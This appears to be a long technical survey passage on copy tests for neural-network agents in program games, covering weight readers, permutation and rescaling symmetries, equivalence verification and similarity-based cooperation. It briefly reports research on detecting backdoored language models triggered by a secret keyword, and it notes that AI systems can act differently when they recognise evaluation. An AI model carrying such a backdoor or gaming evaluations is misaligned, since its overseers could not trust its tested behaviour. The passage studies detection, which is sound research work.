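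No assumption about ties between biases is needed here. It is needed for the larger class of quantities that ignore neuron order but can depend on more than the function the network computes, such as the sum of the squared weights. Without it, readers cannot approximate all of these quantities. Dayan and colleagues' counterexample is a pair of tied networks similar to the earlier pair built from a hexagon and from two triangles.

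Message passing cannot distinguish the hexagon from the triangles. In both networks, every neuron in the first layer connects to two neurons in the second with weight 1, and every neuron in the second layer connects to two in the first. All neurons in a layer start with the same features and receive the same messages, so their features stay identical after any number of rounds. The reader therefore cannot detect whether the connections form one ring or two. Because the second weight matrices of the two networks have different ranks, the reader also cannot compute a quantity that depends on the rank.

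Readers can approximate every continuous quantity that ignores neuron order if the networks they read are in general position. The proof uses the fact that sorting neurons by bias is continuous on such networks.

The reader's inability to distinguish certain networks does no harm for functional conditioning. If no reader of this kind can distinguish two networks, then by step 2 they compute the same function, and an agent that conditions on the function should treat them alike.

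| Pair of networks | Reordering turns one into the other? | Can some reader separate them? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A with neurons swapped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hexagon and two triangles | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and A′ | No | Yes | No |

A reader that distinguishes more networks can be worse. Dayan and colleagues show that the attention-based reader of *Neural Functional Transformers* can output 8/33 for one network in their tied pair and 16/33 for the other. Both networks compute 8·relu(x), so an agent that relied on this difference would refuse an equivalent opponent.

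The theorem in step 2 guarantees that a suitable reader exists, but the agent still has to find it. A particular reader can fail to distinguish networks with different functions, as the one that only adds up raw weights fails to distinguish A from A′.

### Exact equivalence and the ramp

The theorem does not cover the rule "cooperate only with networks that compute exactly my function" because the rule is not continuous. The probability of cooperation drops from 1 to 0 if the opponent's function differs at all from the agent's. The theorem does cover the distance D between the two functions, which is the largest difference between their outputs over the permitted inputs.

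Suppose a reader approximates D to within ε. Its output for an exact equivalent, whose true distance is 0, can be as high as ε, so the agent must accept any opponent with a reading up to ε or it will refuse some equivalents. A network whose true distance is 2ε can then pass too. With ε = 0.01 and inputs between −2 and 2, the agent could accept a version of A whose second output weight is 4.99 instead of 5, which has D = 0.02. Like the earlier impostor with a weight of 4.97, this network defects at some inputs where A cooperates because its output is just above the threshold of 9.

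The impostor gains only when x is between about −1.804 and −1.8, and a more accurate reader would narrow that range further. But even a narrow range is enough for the impostor to gain if the players know in advance that x will fall within it.

A gradual rule works better when the network's output is itself the probability of cooperating. Let each program refuse its opponent with probability D/δ, up to a maximum of 1, and otherwise let its network decide. As D grows from 0 to δ, the probability of acceptance falls along a ramp from 1 to 0. Suppose that both networks would cooperate with certainty, and that one player replaces a network with one that defects with probability p. Then D is at least p. The player who switched gains at most p + D/δ from defecting more often, since the test is symmetric and makes this player refuse more often too, and loses G·D/δ because the opponent refuses more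 often. Switching never pays if

δ ≤ G − 1.

At G = 3, a ramp with δ = 1 is steep enough. With p = D = 0.1, for example, the player who switched gets 2.89 points instead of 3. This assumes players can choose only the network, not the program around it. A reader that approximates the ramp to within ε can still allow profitable changes, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to ε.

### Bounded weights and unbounded rescaling

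For any limit on the size of the weights, the theorem provides a reader that is accurate up to that limit. But the weights in an orbit can be arbitrarily large, because a ReLU neuron can be rescaled by any positive factor. Beyond the limit, a reader that ignores only the order of neurons can give any output. For example, the reader that gave 1 for A gives about 296 when A's first neuron is rescaled by 100.

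The agent can solve this by scaling the opponent's neurons to a standard length before applying the reader, as in the standard form but without the sorting. Every network in the agent's own orbit then has the same weights as the agent, apart from their order. If the agent has also merged duplicate neurons, it can safely reject any network that still exceeds the limit. Without merging, a neuron split into two copies with output weights of 100 and −98 could make the agent reject a functionally identical network.

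By design, ScaleGMN gives the same output when a network is rescaled, so its accuracy on a bounded set of networks extends to every rescaled version of them. Dayan and colleagues leave this type of reader out of their theory, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expressive ScaleGMN with messages in both directions can reproduce the output of a network with L layers in L rounds and its gradients in 2L rounds. This is the first step of the argument above, so such readers can also separate any two networks that compute different functions.

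Ignoring order and scale is weaker than functional conditioning, because a reader can ignore both and still give different outputs for two networks that compute the same function. The two networks for the tent function, for example, lie in different orbits. A reader that sums the first entries of the neurons' descriptions, |a|w, gets 4 for one network and −4 for the other, while a reader that sums the neurons' contributions at fixed inputs gets the same totals for both. Both readers have the same symmetries built in and differ only in what they compute from the descriptions.

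### Representing a quantity and learning it

Dayan and colleagues' theorems establish that suitable readers exist, but they do not show whether training will find one, how large it must be, or how well it will do on networks outside the training set. In 2023, *Neural Functional Transformers* noted that readers were still much worse at recognizing pictures from weights than image classifiers were at recognizing the pictures themselves.

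Benchmark results depend a lot on training and design. The picture a network depicts depends only on the network's function, so the theorem applies to the picture tasks for all the equally powerful readers. Yet neural functionals identify 79% of the digits, DWSNets 86%, and the message-passing reader of Kofinas and colleagues 91%, or 95% with extra inputs. Since any of these readers could in principle approximate the others, the differences must come from their limited size and what they learned in training.

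## Training and testing readers that have no symmetry built in

Designers can teach a reader the permutation and rescaling symmetries by example instead of building them in. They can also restrict the networks it reads so that differences in neuron order and scale never arise, or give the weights to a general-purpose language model. None of these methods guarantees that equivalent networks get the same reading, so designers have to measure how often they do.

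### Disguising the training examples

Data augmentation adds altered versions of each training example with the same label. For a weight reader, the designer randomly reorders and rescales the neurons in each training network. Network A would appear as (3, 4, 2, −1, 0, 5), as (−1, 0, 5, 3, 4, 2), as B and in many other forms. The training set also needs networks like A′, with a different label. Without them, a reader could label every example correctly without using the information about which output weight belongs to which neuron.

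The method assumes that the reader will generalize to versions it has not seen. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, so a billion random ones cover less than one in 10⁶¹ of them. The scale factors have no upper limit. If the training versions used factors between 0.1 and 10, an opponent can scale a neuron by a factor of 1,000, and training gives no reason to expect a sensible reading of the result.

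An agent can partly protect itself by scaling the opponent's neurons to length 1 and shuffling them before every reading. The opponent's choice of order then doesn't affect the result. But the result still depends on the agent's own shuffle, so an equivalent network can go unrecognized by chance.

Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, compared augmentation with other designs. They trained two collections of 1,000 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. One collection generated strings from simple artificial languages, and the other recognized handwritten digits rotated by various angles. Each reader compressed a network into 16 numbers, and a second model, the emulator, had to imitate the network's outputs using those numbers.

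Four of the six readers received weights as input, and the other two received only the network's responses to test inputs. The table gives the emulator's error, so lower is better.

| Reader | Input | Error, languages | Error, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary network, augmented | Weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer, augmented | Weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
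| DWSNet adapted to LSTMs | Weights | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed test inputs | Responses | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive test inputs | Responses | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The augmented ordinary network did about as well as the DWSNet, which has neuron order built in. A separate check gave a very different picture. Let E(θ) be the reader's output for a network with weights θ, θ̃ a reordered version and ψ an unrelated network. Herrmann and colleagues computed

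‖E(θ̃) − E(θ)‖ / ‖E(ψ) − E(θ)‖,

which is 0 if the reader ignores the reordering and about 1 if the reordering changes the output as much as switching to an unrelated network would. The DWSNet ignored correct reorderings, as it should. Neither augmented reader showed any sign of doing so, even after training. An agent that compared such readings would refuse its own reordered copies.

The emulator's error did not reveal this because it measures how well the emulator imitates on average, and on the languages none of the weight readers gave it enough information to imitate well. A reader can therefore match a symmetry-respecting design on a benchmark and still fail as a test of whether one network is a copy of another.

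Herrmann and colleagues also tried incorrect reorderings, which move some of an LSTM's weights without moving the others that belong to the same neurons. These reorderings change the function the LSTM computes but left the summary statistics unchanged. The DWSNet was sensitive to them, and training made it more so.

The two readers that used the network's responses were automatically invariant to every symmetry. Adaptive test inputs had an advantage on the languages because the reader could append the network's predicted letter to the next input, and so follow a valid string to its end. A fixed list would have to contain the right string in advance. But adaptive inputs made training less stable.

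### Shared starting weights

Networks trained from the same starting weights tend to keep corresponding neurons in corresponding positions. *Neural Functional Transformers* describes an earlier reader, INR2VEC, that relies on this tendency and so requires all the networks it reads to be trained from the same starting weights. Players in a program game could adopt the same rule by publishing one starting weight vector for everyone to use. An agent could then use an ordinary reader or compare weights position by position.

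This works only if every player follows the rule and nobody reorders or rescales the network afterwards. An owner who saves the neurons in a different order will probably be unable to cooperate with anyone. The rule also doesn't protect against impostors, because an opponent can start from the published weights like everyone else and then fine-tune the network to defect in a few situations.

A recent version of the idea freezes the shared network and trains only a small correction to it. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) found in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* that this restriction gives the weights a usable structure, particularly when the correction is multiplicative. The usual additive correction is a product BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and r is small.

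Like the query and key matrices in attention, B and A can change while their product stays the same. For instance, with r = 1, B = 2 and A = 3 give the same correction as B = 6 and A = 1. An agent should therefore compare the products.

Readers for networks that encode pictures no longer require those networks to share starting weights. *Neural Functional Transformers* extends INR2VEC to independently trained networks by using a reader that ignores neuron order. The reader produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and is trained to make each list detailed enough to rebuild its patch. A classifier using these lists recognized 98.5% of handwritten digits, compared with 92.9% for neural functionals applied directly to the same networks. On small colour photographs, the figures were 63.4% and 46.6%.

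### Language models as readers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network was trained to do from its raw weights. In one experiment, Astra received the weights of a game-playing network as 17,253 numbers, with no tools and no way to run the network, and identified the game as Breakout.

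Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the game result is based on four correct answers. The prompt also labelled each group of inputs by its role, such as "agent" or "obstacles", so every first-layer weight corresponds to a known object and position on the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn these weights into a heatmap that shows, for example, Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

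*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Both named the game in 12 of 12 cases, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so their answers came from the weights.

On three new games, however, Astra recovered the board layout but missed most of the rules. It identified Whac-A-Mole in all three runs and found the nine holes, but it wrongly inferred that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. The agent has to choose the "no-op" action to hit the mole.

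A copy test based on this kind of reading would miss changes in the later layers. A′ has the same hidden neurons as A and differs only in its output weights, so a reader that relies mostly on the first layer is unlikely to distinguish them. The name of the game a network plays is also too coarse for a copy test, because good and bad Breakout players get the same name.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar weakness when the output classes were renumbered. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs whose vehicle classes are normally numbered 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed renumbered them 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the vehicle group at its new position but still named the classes in the usual order, and it misinterpreted all nine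 pairs of classes that it tried to interpret.

This was a single run, but the mistake would be serious in a game where a network has one output for "cooperate" and another for "defect". Exchanging the two outputs reverses every action, so a reader that relies on the usual order would classify a defector as a cooperator.

Models that misbehave only after a rare signal are even harder to detect. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which wrote gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could be luck. In another test, Astra had to pick out a small add-on that made a language model insert malicious links or refuse to help when the secret keyword appeared. It was right in 13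 of 32 runs at one setting and 17 of 32 at another. Guessing would give 16, and Astra never found a keyword.

These models had no special training in reading weights. Ahmed describes one approach that adds such training, Weight Oracles, in which fine-tuned language models simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, using ordinary code for some of the arithmetic.

### Reading disguised game strategies

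Crayton asked the same kind of question about the recurrent networks for repeated games described earlier, whose behaviour can be checked exactly. At every step, these networks take as input the opponent's last action and a marker for the first round.

Crayton used three kinds of network. A compiler generated the plain networks directly from strategies, so each strategy's structure is visible in the weights. The disguised networks compute the same functions, but with permuted, rescaled and padded hidden units. The rest came from ordinary training. Crayton checked each network against its intended strategy on every sequence of opponent moves up to a fixed length and discarded any that failed.

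The reader was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model. It gave three separate replies per network, without tools or feedback. In one task, it had to state the network's action after every sequence of up to three opponent moves, including the empty sequence, for a total of 15 histories. In another, it had to write the network's strategy as a state machine, which lists internal states, the action in each, and the next state after each opponent move. Crayton counted a state machine as correct if it matched the network on every sequence of up to ten moves.

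| Task | Plain | Disguised | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 actions correct | 21 of 21 | 13 of 15 | Not tested |
| State machine correct, same six strategies in each group | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Guessing would get all 15 actions right about once in 33,000 attempts. Both misses in the disguised group were on the same strategy, and both times the model gave the right actions shifted by one position. The disguise did not measurably reduce accuracy on the state machines.

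State machines suit a copy test because an algorithm can merge states that behave alike and then check whether two machines are the same apart from the names of their states. The result depends only on behaviour, so neuron order, scale, padding and hidden symmetries don't affect it. The test is exact if both readings are right. Across all three groups, 61 of 66 replies gave the correct machine by this test. One of the five failures was a machine with 36 states for a strategy that needs two.

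The list of 15 actions is a much weaker basis because it covers only the first four rounds. An impostor that plays exactly like the original for four rounds and defects from the fifth onward has the same list, so even a perfect reader would always accept it. In Crayton's games, another round follows with probability 0.9, so about 66% of games would reach the fifth round.

Crayton's repair task suggests that small differences are hard to find. Crayton changed a policy's action in one state, which altered two of the 1,218 weights, and asked the model to find and correct the fault. In 5 of 18 replies, the model identified the shortest sequence of moves that exposed the fault, and in 4 it repaired the network. The task is harder than comparing two networks because the model had to work out the correct policy from a description of the opponents. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing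 and writing weights, also reports that language models lack the precision for such repairs.

Reading the weights revealed nothing that could not be learned from the networks' behaviour. A simple search that was given the number of states and could only query the networks for their actions recovered 5 of 8 machines after 16 queries and all 8 after 256.

The results come from one language model and very small networks. The 15 replies on disguised action lists cover only five networks, and the disguises followed a fixed procedure that was not designed to mislead the reader. No agent used the readings to play a game. No published experiment appears to have had weight-reading agents play against permuted or rescaled copies of themselves, so a designer has to estimate the two error rates separately and calculate what they would mean in a game.

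### An audit for any copy test

The audit needs two sets of networks. One contains permuted or rescaled copies, which the test should accept as equivalent, and the other contains networks with similar weights but different behaviour, which it should reject. The reader must not have been trained on any of these networks.

1. Choose a sample of networks like those the agent expects to meet.
2. Make disguised equivalents of each network with the changes in the first table below, separately and in combination. Confirm that each one gives the same outputs as its original.
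3. Run the copy test on every pair. The share of refusals estimates β. Record it for each type of disguise as well as overall.
4. Make near neighbours with the changes in the second table. Confirm that each one behaves differently in a way that would earn it points.
5. Look for the neighbour that the test accepts most often. Then run the test on that neighbour again with fresh readings, and use only these to estimate α.
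6. Calculate confidence intervals for both rates and insert the upper limits into the cost inequality.

| Disguise | How to make it |
|---|---|
| New order | Shuffle the neurons of every hidden layer |
| Extreme scales | Multiply ReLU neurons by factors such as 2¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Ties | Rescale neurons with positive biases so that every bias is 1 |
| Changed width | Add neurons with output weight 0, or split a neuron into two equal halves |

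Rescaling by powers of two normally avoids rounding errors, so the disguised network stays exactly equivalent. An opponent can also easily rescale neurons so that their biases are equal, which could confuse any test that sorts neurons by raw bias. For example, two neurons might have incoming weight, bias and output weight (3, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 6). Dividing the incoming weight and bias by 4 in the first neuron and by 2 in the second, and multiplying the output weights by the same factors, gives (0.75, 1, 8) and (0.5, 1, 12), so both biases are 1.

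| Near neighbour | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Two output weights exchanged, as in A′ | Whether the test keeps each neuron's weights together |
| Rows of a recurrent matrix reordered, columns left alone | Whether the test accepts incomplete permutations |
| Sign of a very small weight flipped | Whether the tolerance depends on scale |
| Outputs for "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged | Whether the test reads the last layer |
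| Defection only in late rounds or after a rare signal | Whether the test covers unusual situations |

The fifth step looks for the worst neighbour because α depends on the impostor most likely to pass. β is an average, so it is accurate only if the disguises occur about as often in the sample as they will among real partners.

If the test is deterministic, the audit can stop at the first accepted neighbour that defects whenever the original would cooperate, because α is then 1. A language model can give different replies to the same weights, so the audit has to run the model several times on each impostor to estimate how often it is accepted.

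### A worked example

Suppose a designer audits a language-model reader for the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3, where the condition is 3α + 2β ≤ 2. The reader rejects 2 of 15 disguised equivalents, the same count as in Crayton's disguised group. It accepts the worst impostor in 6 of 20 fresh readings. The second count is invented because Crayton did not test near neighbours.

The estimates are β = 2/15 ≈ 0.13 and α = 0.30, so 3α + 2β is about 1.17 and the test seems to pass comfortably. With samples this small, the true rates could be much higher. The Wilson interval, which Crayton also uses, gives a range of plausible values for a rate p observed in n trials:

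[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 2 refusals in 15, the interval is centered at 0.208 with a half-width of 0.171, so β lies between about 0.04 and 0.38. The table compares this audit with a larger one with the same rates.

| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalents refused | 2 of 15 | 20 of 150 |
| Interval for β | 0.04 to 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
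| Impostor accepted | 6 of 20 | 60 of 200 |
| Interval for α | 0.15 to 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 3α + 2β at the estimates | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3α + 2β at the upper limits | 2.31 | 1.49 |

The large audit can show that the condition holds, at least for the impostors the designer tried, but the small one cannot, because its value at the upper limits is above 2. Each upper limit is too low in about 2.5% of audits, so both are high enough in about 95%.

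Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a test accepts 18 of 18 equivalents, the interval for β still extends to 0.18.

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated readings of one network are not independent evidence about other networks. Crayton's 15 replies came from five disguised networks, and both errors occurred on the same one. The reader therefore made errors on 1 of the 5 networks, which gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.62. One reading each of 150 networks gives a better estimate of β than ten readings each of 15.

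Clustered errors also limit what an agent can gain by reading the opponent three times and following the majority. If errors were independent, voting would lower β in the example from 0.13 to about 0.05 and α from 0.30 to about 0.22. But DeepSeek misread Crayton's difficult network in two of three replies, so an agent following the majority would still have refused it. Voting also raises the chance of accepting any impostor that passes more than half of the individual readings.

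## Comparing the functions instead of the weights

An agent that compares two networks by their weights has to account for neuron order and scale. It can avoid this by comparing the functions directly, either by proving that they agree on every permitted input or by running both networks on a sample of inputs. It can also predict what the opponent will do without determining whether the opponent is a copy.

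### Subtracting one network from the other

To check whether two networks are exactly equivalent, an agent can combine them into one network that computes the first network's output minus the second's on the same input. The combined network contains the hidden neurons of both and reverses the signs of the second network's output weights. The two originals compute the same function exactly when the combined network outputs zero for every input.

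For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* gives a fast way to find out, closely related to Theiss and colleagues' criterion:

1. Group the neurons that bend at the same place. Every neuron in a group has the form a·relu(c·g(x)), where g is the same for the whole group and c can be positive or negative.
2. Add up a·|c| in each group. If any total is not zero, the networks differ. If all totals are zero, the bends cancel, and the combined network computes a linear function plus a constant.
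3. With n inputs, evaluate this function at n + 1 points that do not all lie in one flat subspace. If it is zero at all of them, it is zero everywhere.

Subtracting network B from network A gives

2·relu(3x + 4) + 5·relu(−x) − 10·relu(−0.5x) − relu(6x + 8).

The total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for the neurons that bend at −4/3 and 5 × 1 − 10 × 0.5 = 0 for those that bend at 0, so the difference between A and B is a straight line. Both networks output 8 at x = 0 and 14 at x = 1, so the difference is zero everywhere and the networks are equivalent. For A and A′, the total at −4/3 is 2 − 5 = −3, so they differ.

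The method also accepts the two networks for the tent function, because step 2 ignores the sign of c. With exact arithmetic, this copy test has α = β = 0.

### Why a second hidden layer makes the problem hard

With two or more hidden layers, the bends no longer lie along fixed lines or planes that an algorithm can check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that the problem is coNP-complete in this case, by turning a logic puzzle into a network.

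The puzzle is satisfiability: given a list of clauses such as "x₁ is false" and "x₁ or x₂ is true", decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It starts from 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of variables, and subtracts two kinds of penalty:

- for each clause, relu(1 − s), where s adds up xⱼ for every variable that the clause wants true and 1 − xⱼ for every variable that it wants false;
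- for each input, its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1.

A final ReLU replaces negative results with zero. For the two clauses above, the network outputs 1/3 at (0, 1), the only solution, and 0 at the other three combinations of 0 and 1.

If the puzzle has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere. If some coordinate of the input is at least 1/(n + 1) away from both 0 and 1, the distance penalty is at least 1/(n + 1), which cancels the starting value. Any other input is close to a combination of 0s and 1s that violates some clause, and the penalty for that clause is at least 1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which also cancels the starting value.

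The distance penalty is necessary. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". But the input (½, ½) incurs no clause penalty, so without the distance penalty the network would output 1/3 there.

A fast test for whether a network always outputs zero would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which would imply P = NP. A single input where the outputs differ proves that two networks are not equivalent, but some equivalent pairs probably have no comparably short proof of equivalence.

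This is a worst-case result, and the networks in the proof are unusual. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they have 4n + m neurons in the first hidden layer, far more than their n inputs, and all their weights are 0, ±1 or ±2. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that equivalence can be checked in polynomial time for networks with two hidden layers if the weights are generic and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Their algorithm follows directly from their description of the hidden symmetries in such networks. The networks in the hardness proof violate both the weight and width conditions.

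An opponent could deliberately submit a network that is hard to check, so an agent can set a time limit and refuse any opponent whose network takes longer. This keeps α at 0 and raises β only for partners with such networks, which a player who wants to cooperate has no reason to submit.

### Proving that two networks almost agree

Rounding can make the outputs of two copies differ slightly, so an agent that compares functions usually has to test for something weaker than exact equality. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for every permitted input. They are top-1 equivalent if, for every permitted input, both networks have the same largest output. When one output stands for "cooperate" and another for "defect", top-1 equivalent networks always take the same action given the same input.

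Top-1 equivalence suits the Prisoner's Dilemma better because the payoffs depend only on actions. The earlier impostor, with an output weight of 4.97 instead of 5, is ε-equivalent to A for ε = 0.1 on inputs between −2 and 2, but it sometimes defects where A cooperates. Conversely, doubling both outputs of a network changes their values a lot but never changes the action.

Verifying either property is coNP-complete. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves this for ε-equivalence and describes the two kinds of tool available at the time. One translates both networks into a single optimization problem. It works for networks with quite different weights, so neuron order should matter little, but it handled only small cases, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 inputs and a combined 84 ReLU neurons.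 The other follows ranges of values through both networks and relies on their weights being similar. The paper's own method splits the inputs into regions on which both networks are linear. Its first version took about 15 hours in total for nine comparisons, even with one optimization.

Following ranges gives a loose bound on the difference between two networks if the tool treats them separately. For inputs between −2 and 2, network A outputs between 6.7 and 20. For two exact copies of A, the ranges alone would show only that the outputs differ by at most 13.3, although their outputs are always equal.

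Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, instead bound the difference between the networks at every layer. If v₁ and v₂ are the values that enter corresponding layers, the difference before the ReLUs is

W₁(v₁ − v₂) + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

All three terms are zero in every layer for two identical networks and stay small for similar ones. The tool, VeryDiff, splits the permitted inputs into smaller regions whenever its bounds are too loose. In eight of nine comparisons with other tools on ε-equivalence, its median speedup was more than tenfold. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it was more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier.

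This advantage depends on neuron order. If one copy of A has its neurons swapped, VeryDiff compares 3x + 4 with −x in the first position, and their difference ranges from −4 to 12 even though the networks are equivalent. VeryDiff should therefore lose most of its speed when neurons are reordered, and an agent would do better to match the neurons before verifying the aligned networks. A wrong match can make a proof harder to find, but any proof found is still valid, so α stays at 0.

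Bounding the difference between the networks' outputs does not help prove top-1 equivalence. Where A's outputs for "cooperate" and "defect" are equal, even a tiny difference in the other network's outputs can reverse the action. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the reference network is confident, meaning that softmax gives its preferred output a probability of at least c. That output then exceeds every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)), which is about 2.2 for c = 0.9. If each output differs between the networks by less than half that margin, about 1.1, they choose the same action wherever the reference network is at least 90% confident. VeryDiff certified more than four times as many cases of this property as the general verifier.

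A copy test is vulnerable on the uncovered inputs. The impostor with a weight of 4.97 acts differently from A only where A is almost undecided. An agent could protect itself by defecting whenever its own confidence is below c, but it would lose some cooperation with real copies.

The size of the input also affects how hard it is to prove equivalence. In the examples here, the network's only input is a number describing the situation, and a separate program compares the weights. If the network itself took as input the 1,218 weights of an opponent like Crayton's, a proof of equivalence would have to cover a space of at least 1,218 dimensions.

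### A game in which players see only their similarity

An agent can accept a less certain answer and compare outputs on a sample of inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* builds a game around this kind of measurement. In a difference game:

1. Each player submits a policy, which turns a number into a probability of each action.
2. A difference function, which may be random, compares the two policies and gives each policy a number.
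3. The policies choose their actions, and the original game determines the payoffs.

Neither policy sees the other's weights, so two policies that compute the same function respond identically to the same number. This prevents a network from exploiting a copy of itself whose weights have been permuted.

The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at most a threshold θ. In the earlier example with such policies, where random noise between 0 and 1 blurred the gap between the two thresholds, there are exactly two kinds of equilibrium when G is at least 2. In the first, both thresholds are 0 or lower and both players always defect. In the second, both players choose the same threshold θ, which is above 0 and at most 1. Each player then cooperates with probability θ, so at G = 3 each earns 1 + 2θ, which is 2 points when θ is 0.5 and the full 3 when θ is 1.

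The shape of the noise limits how much cooperation is possible. If G = 2 and the noise has a single peak, both players must choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it cannot lie above the peak. With normally distributed noise, half of all values fall below the peak, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that matches Tennenholtz's result for program equilibria. In any game, an outcome can be an equilibrium under some difference function exactly when each player gets at least the payoff that the opponent cannot stop them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that payoff is 1 point.

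A difference function with only two values is enough. It returns 0 if both players submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise, so it is a perfect copy test. Each prescribed policy plays its part of the outcome after a 0 and punishes the opponent after a 1.

The theorem allows very unequal outcomes because the difference function can count two different policies as similar. At G = 2, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates two thirds of the time, which gives them 4/3 and 7/3 points. A second theorem, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, assumes that the function treats the players symmetrically, that no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than its copy does, and that players learn little about their opponent from high values. Under these assumptions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

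### Learning to cooperate with similar networks

To test whether neural networks could learn such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues made the actions more complex by having each player choose a function instead of one of two moves. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection. A player loses points equal to the distance between its own function and the defecting one, plus G times the distance between the opponent's function and the cooperating one. With G = 5 and a distance of 1 between the two fixed functions, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5.

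Each policy was a neural network with two kinds of input: the perceived difference y and a point x at which to evaluate f. The difference between policies π₁ and π₂ was the average distance between their outputs,

D(π₁, π₂) = E[d(π₁(y, x), π₂(y, x))],

over randomly drawn values of y and x, plus noise.

The players took turns improving their networks against each other. In some runs, each network was first pretrained to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. Pretraining taught the networks to cooperate when y was low and to move toward defection as y rose.

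| | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 | 26 |
| Runs that reached partial cooperation | 26 | 0 |
| Average payoff | −2.77 | −5.26 |

The average of −2.77 is a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs in a run differed by only 0.04 on average. Without pretraining, cooperation could not start, because a policy that cooperates with similar opponents is the best reply to itself, but defecting is better against most other policies. Even the pretrained networks, which cooperated almost fully at first, partly unlearned cooperation.

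Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a policy pretrained against random networks may cooperate with opponents that are too dissimilar to it, because it has learned to tell copies from random networks but not from networks trained to exploit it.

### Which inputs the test samples

No symmetry changes the measure D. If s is a symmetry and w a weight vector, the networks with weights w and s(w) give the same output for every y and x, so replacing one with the other changes none of the distances that D averages. The argument applies to any symmetry, including reordering, rescaling, split neurons and hidden symmetries. It also shows that D = 0 for any two equivalent networks, even if they are in different orbits.

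Whether a test falsely accepts a different network depends on which inputs it samples. Networks A and A′ both output 7 at x = −1, so a test that used only this input would measure a difference of 0. At x = −2 the difference is 6, and at x = 0 it is 12. A different network can also match the original everywhere except in a narrow range of inputs. If that range contains 1% of the sampling distribution, 100 random inputs all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

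Rare defections also earn little, however. Suppose that the players choose only their networks, and that the original network always cooperates. Each program secretly draws one test situation from the same distribution as the real one, and refuses if the networks act differently there. A player now switches to a network that defects in a share p of situations. This player's own program defects with probability at most 2p, since it can refuse as well, and the opponent's program refuses with probability p. The player who switched earns at most

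2p + G(1 − p) = G − (G − 2)p,

so switching never pays when G is at least 2. A single test input is enough to deter the impostor, although it would miss a 1% defector 99% of the time.

The result holds only if the opponent cannot tell test situations from real ones. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program tested only on certain inputs can behave differently on all others without being detected, and they compare this to AI systems that recognize when someone is evaluating them. The opponent can also read any inputs or random seed stored in the test, so the program must draw its test inputs only after both players have submitted.

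### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

An agent can cooperate safely with an opponent that will cooperate with it, even if that opponent is not a copy. Critch and colleagues introduced DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which works on this principle. It searches all proofs up to k symbols long for one which shows that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot. If DupocBot finds such a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

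DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

Against itself, DupocBot seems to face a circle, since each side waits for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves it:

1. Let S be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".
2. The program's code shows that if a short enough proof of S exists, the search will find it and S will be true. The proof system can verify this.
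3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

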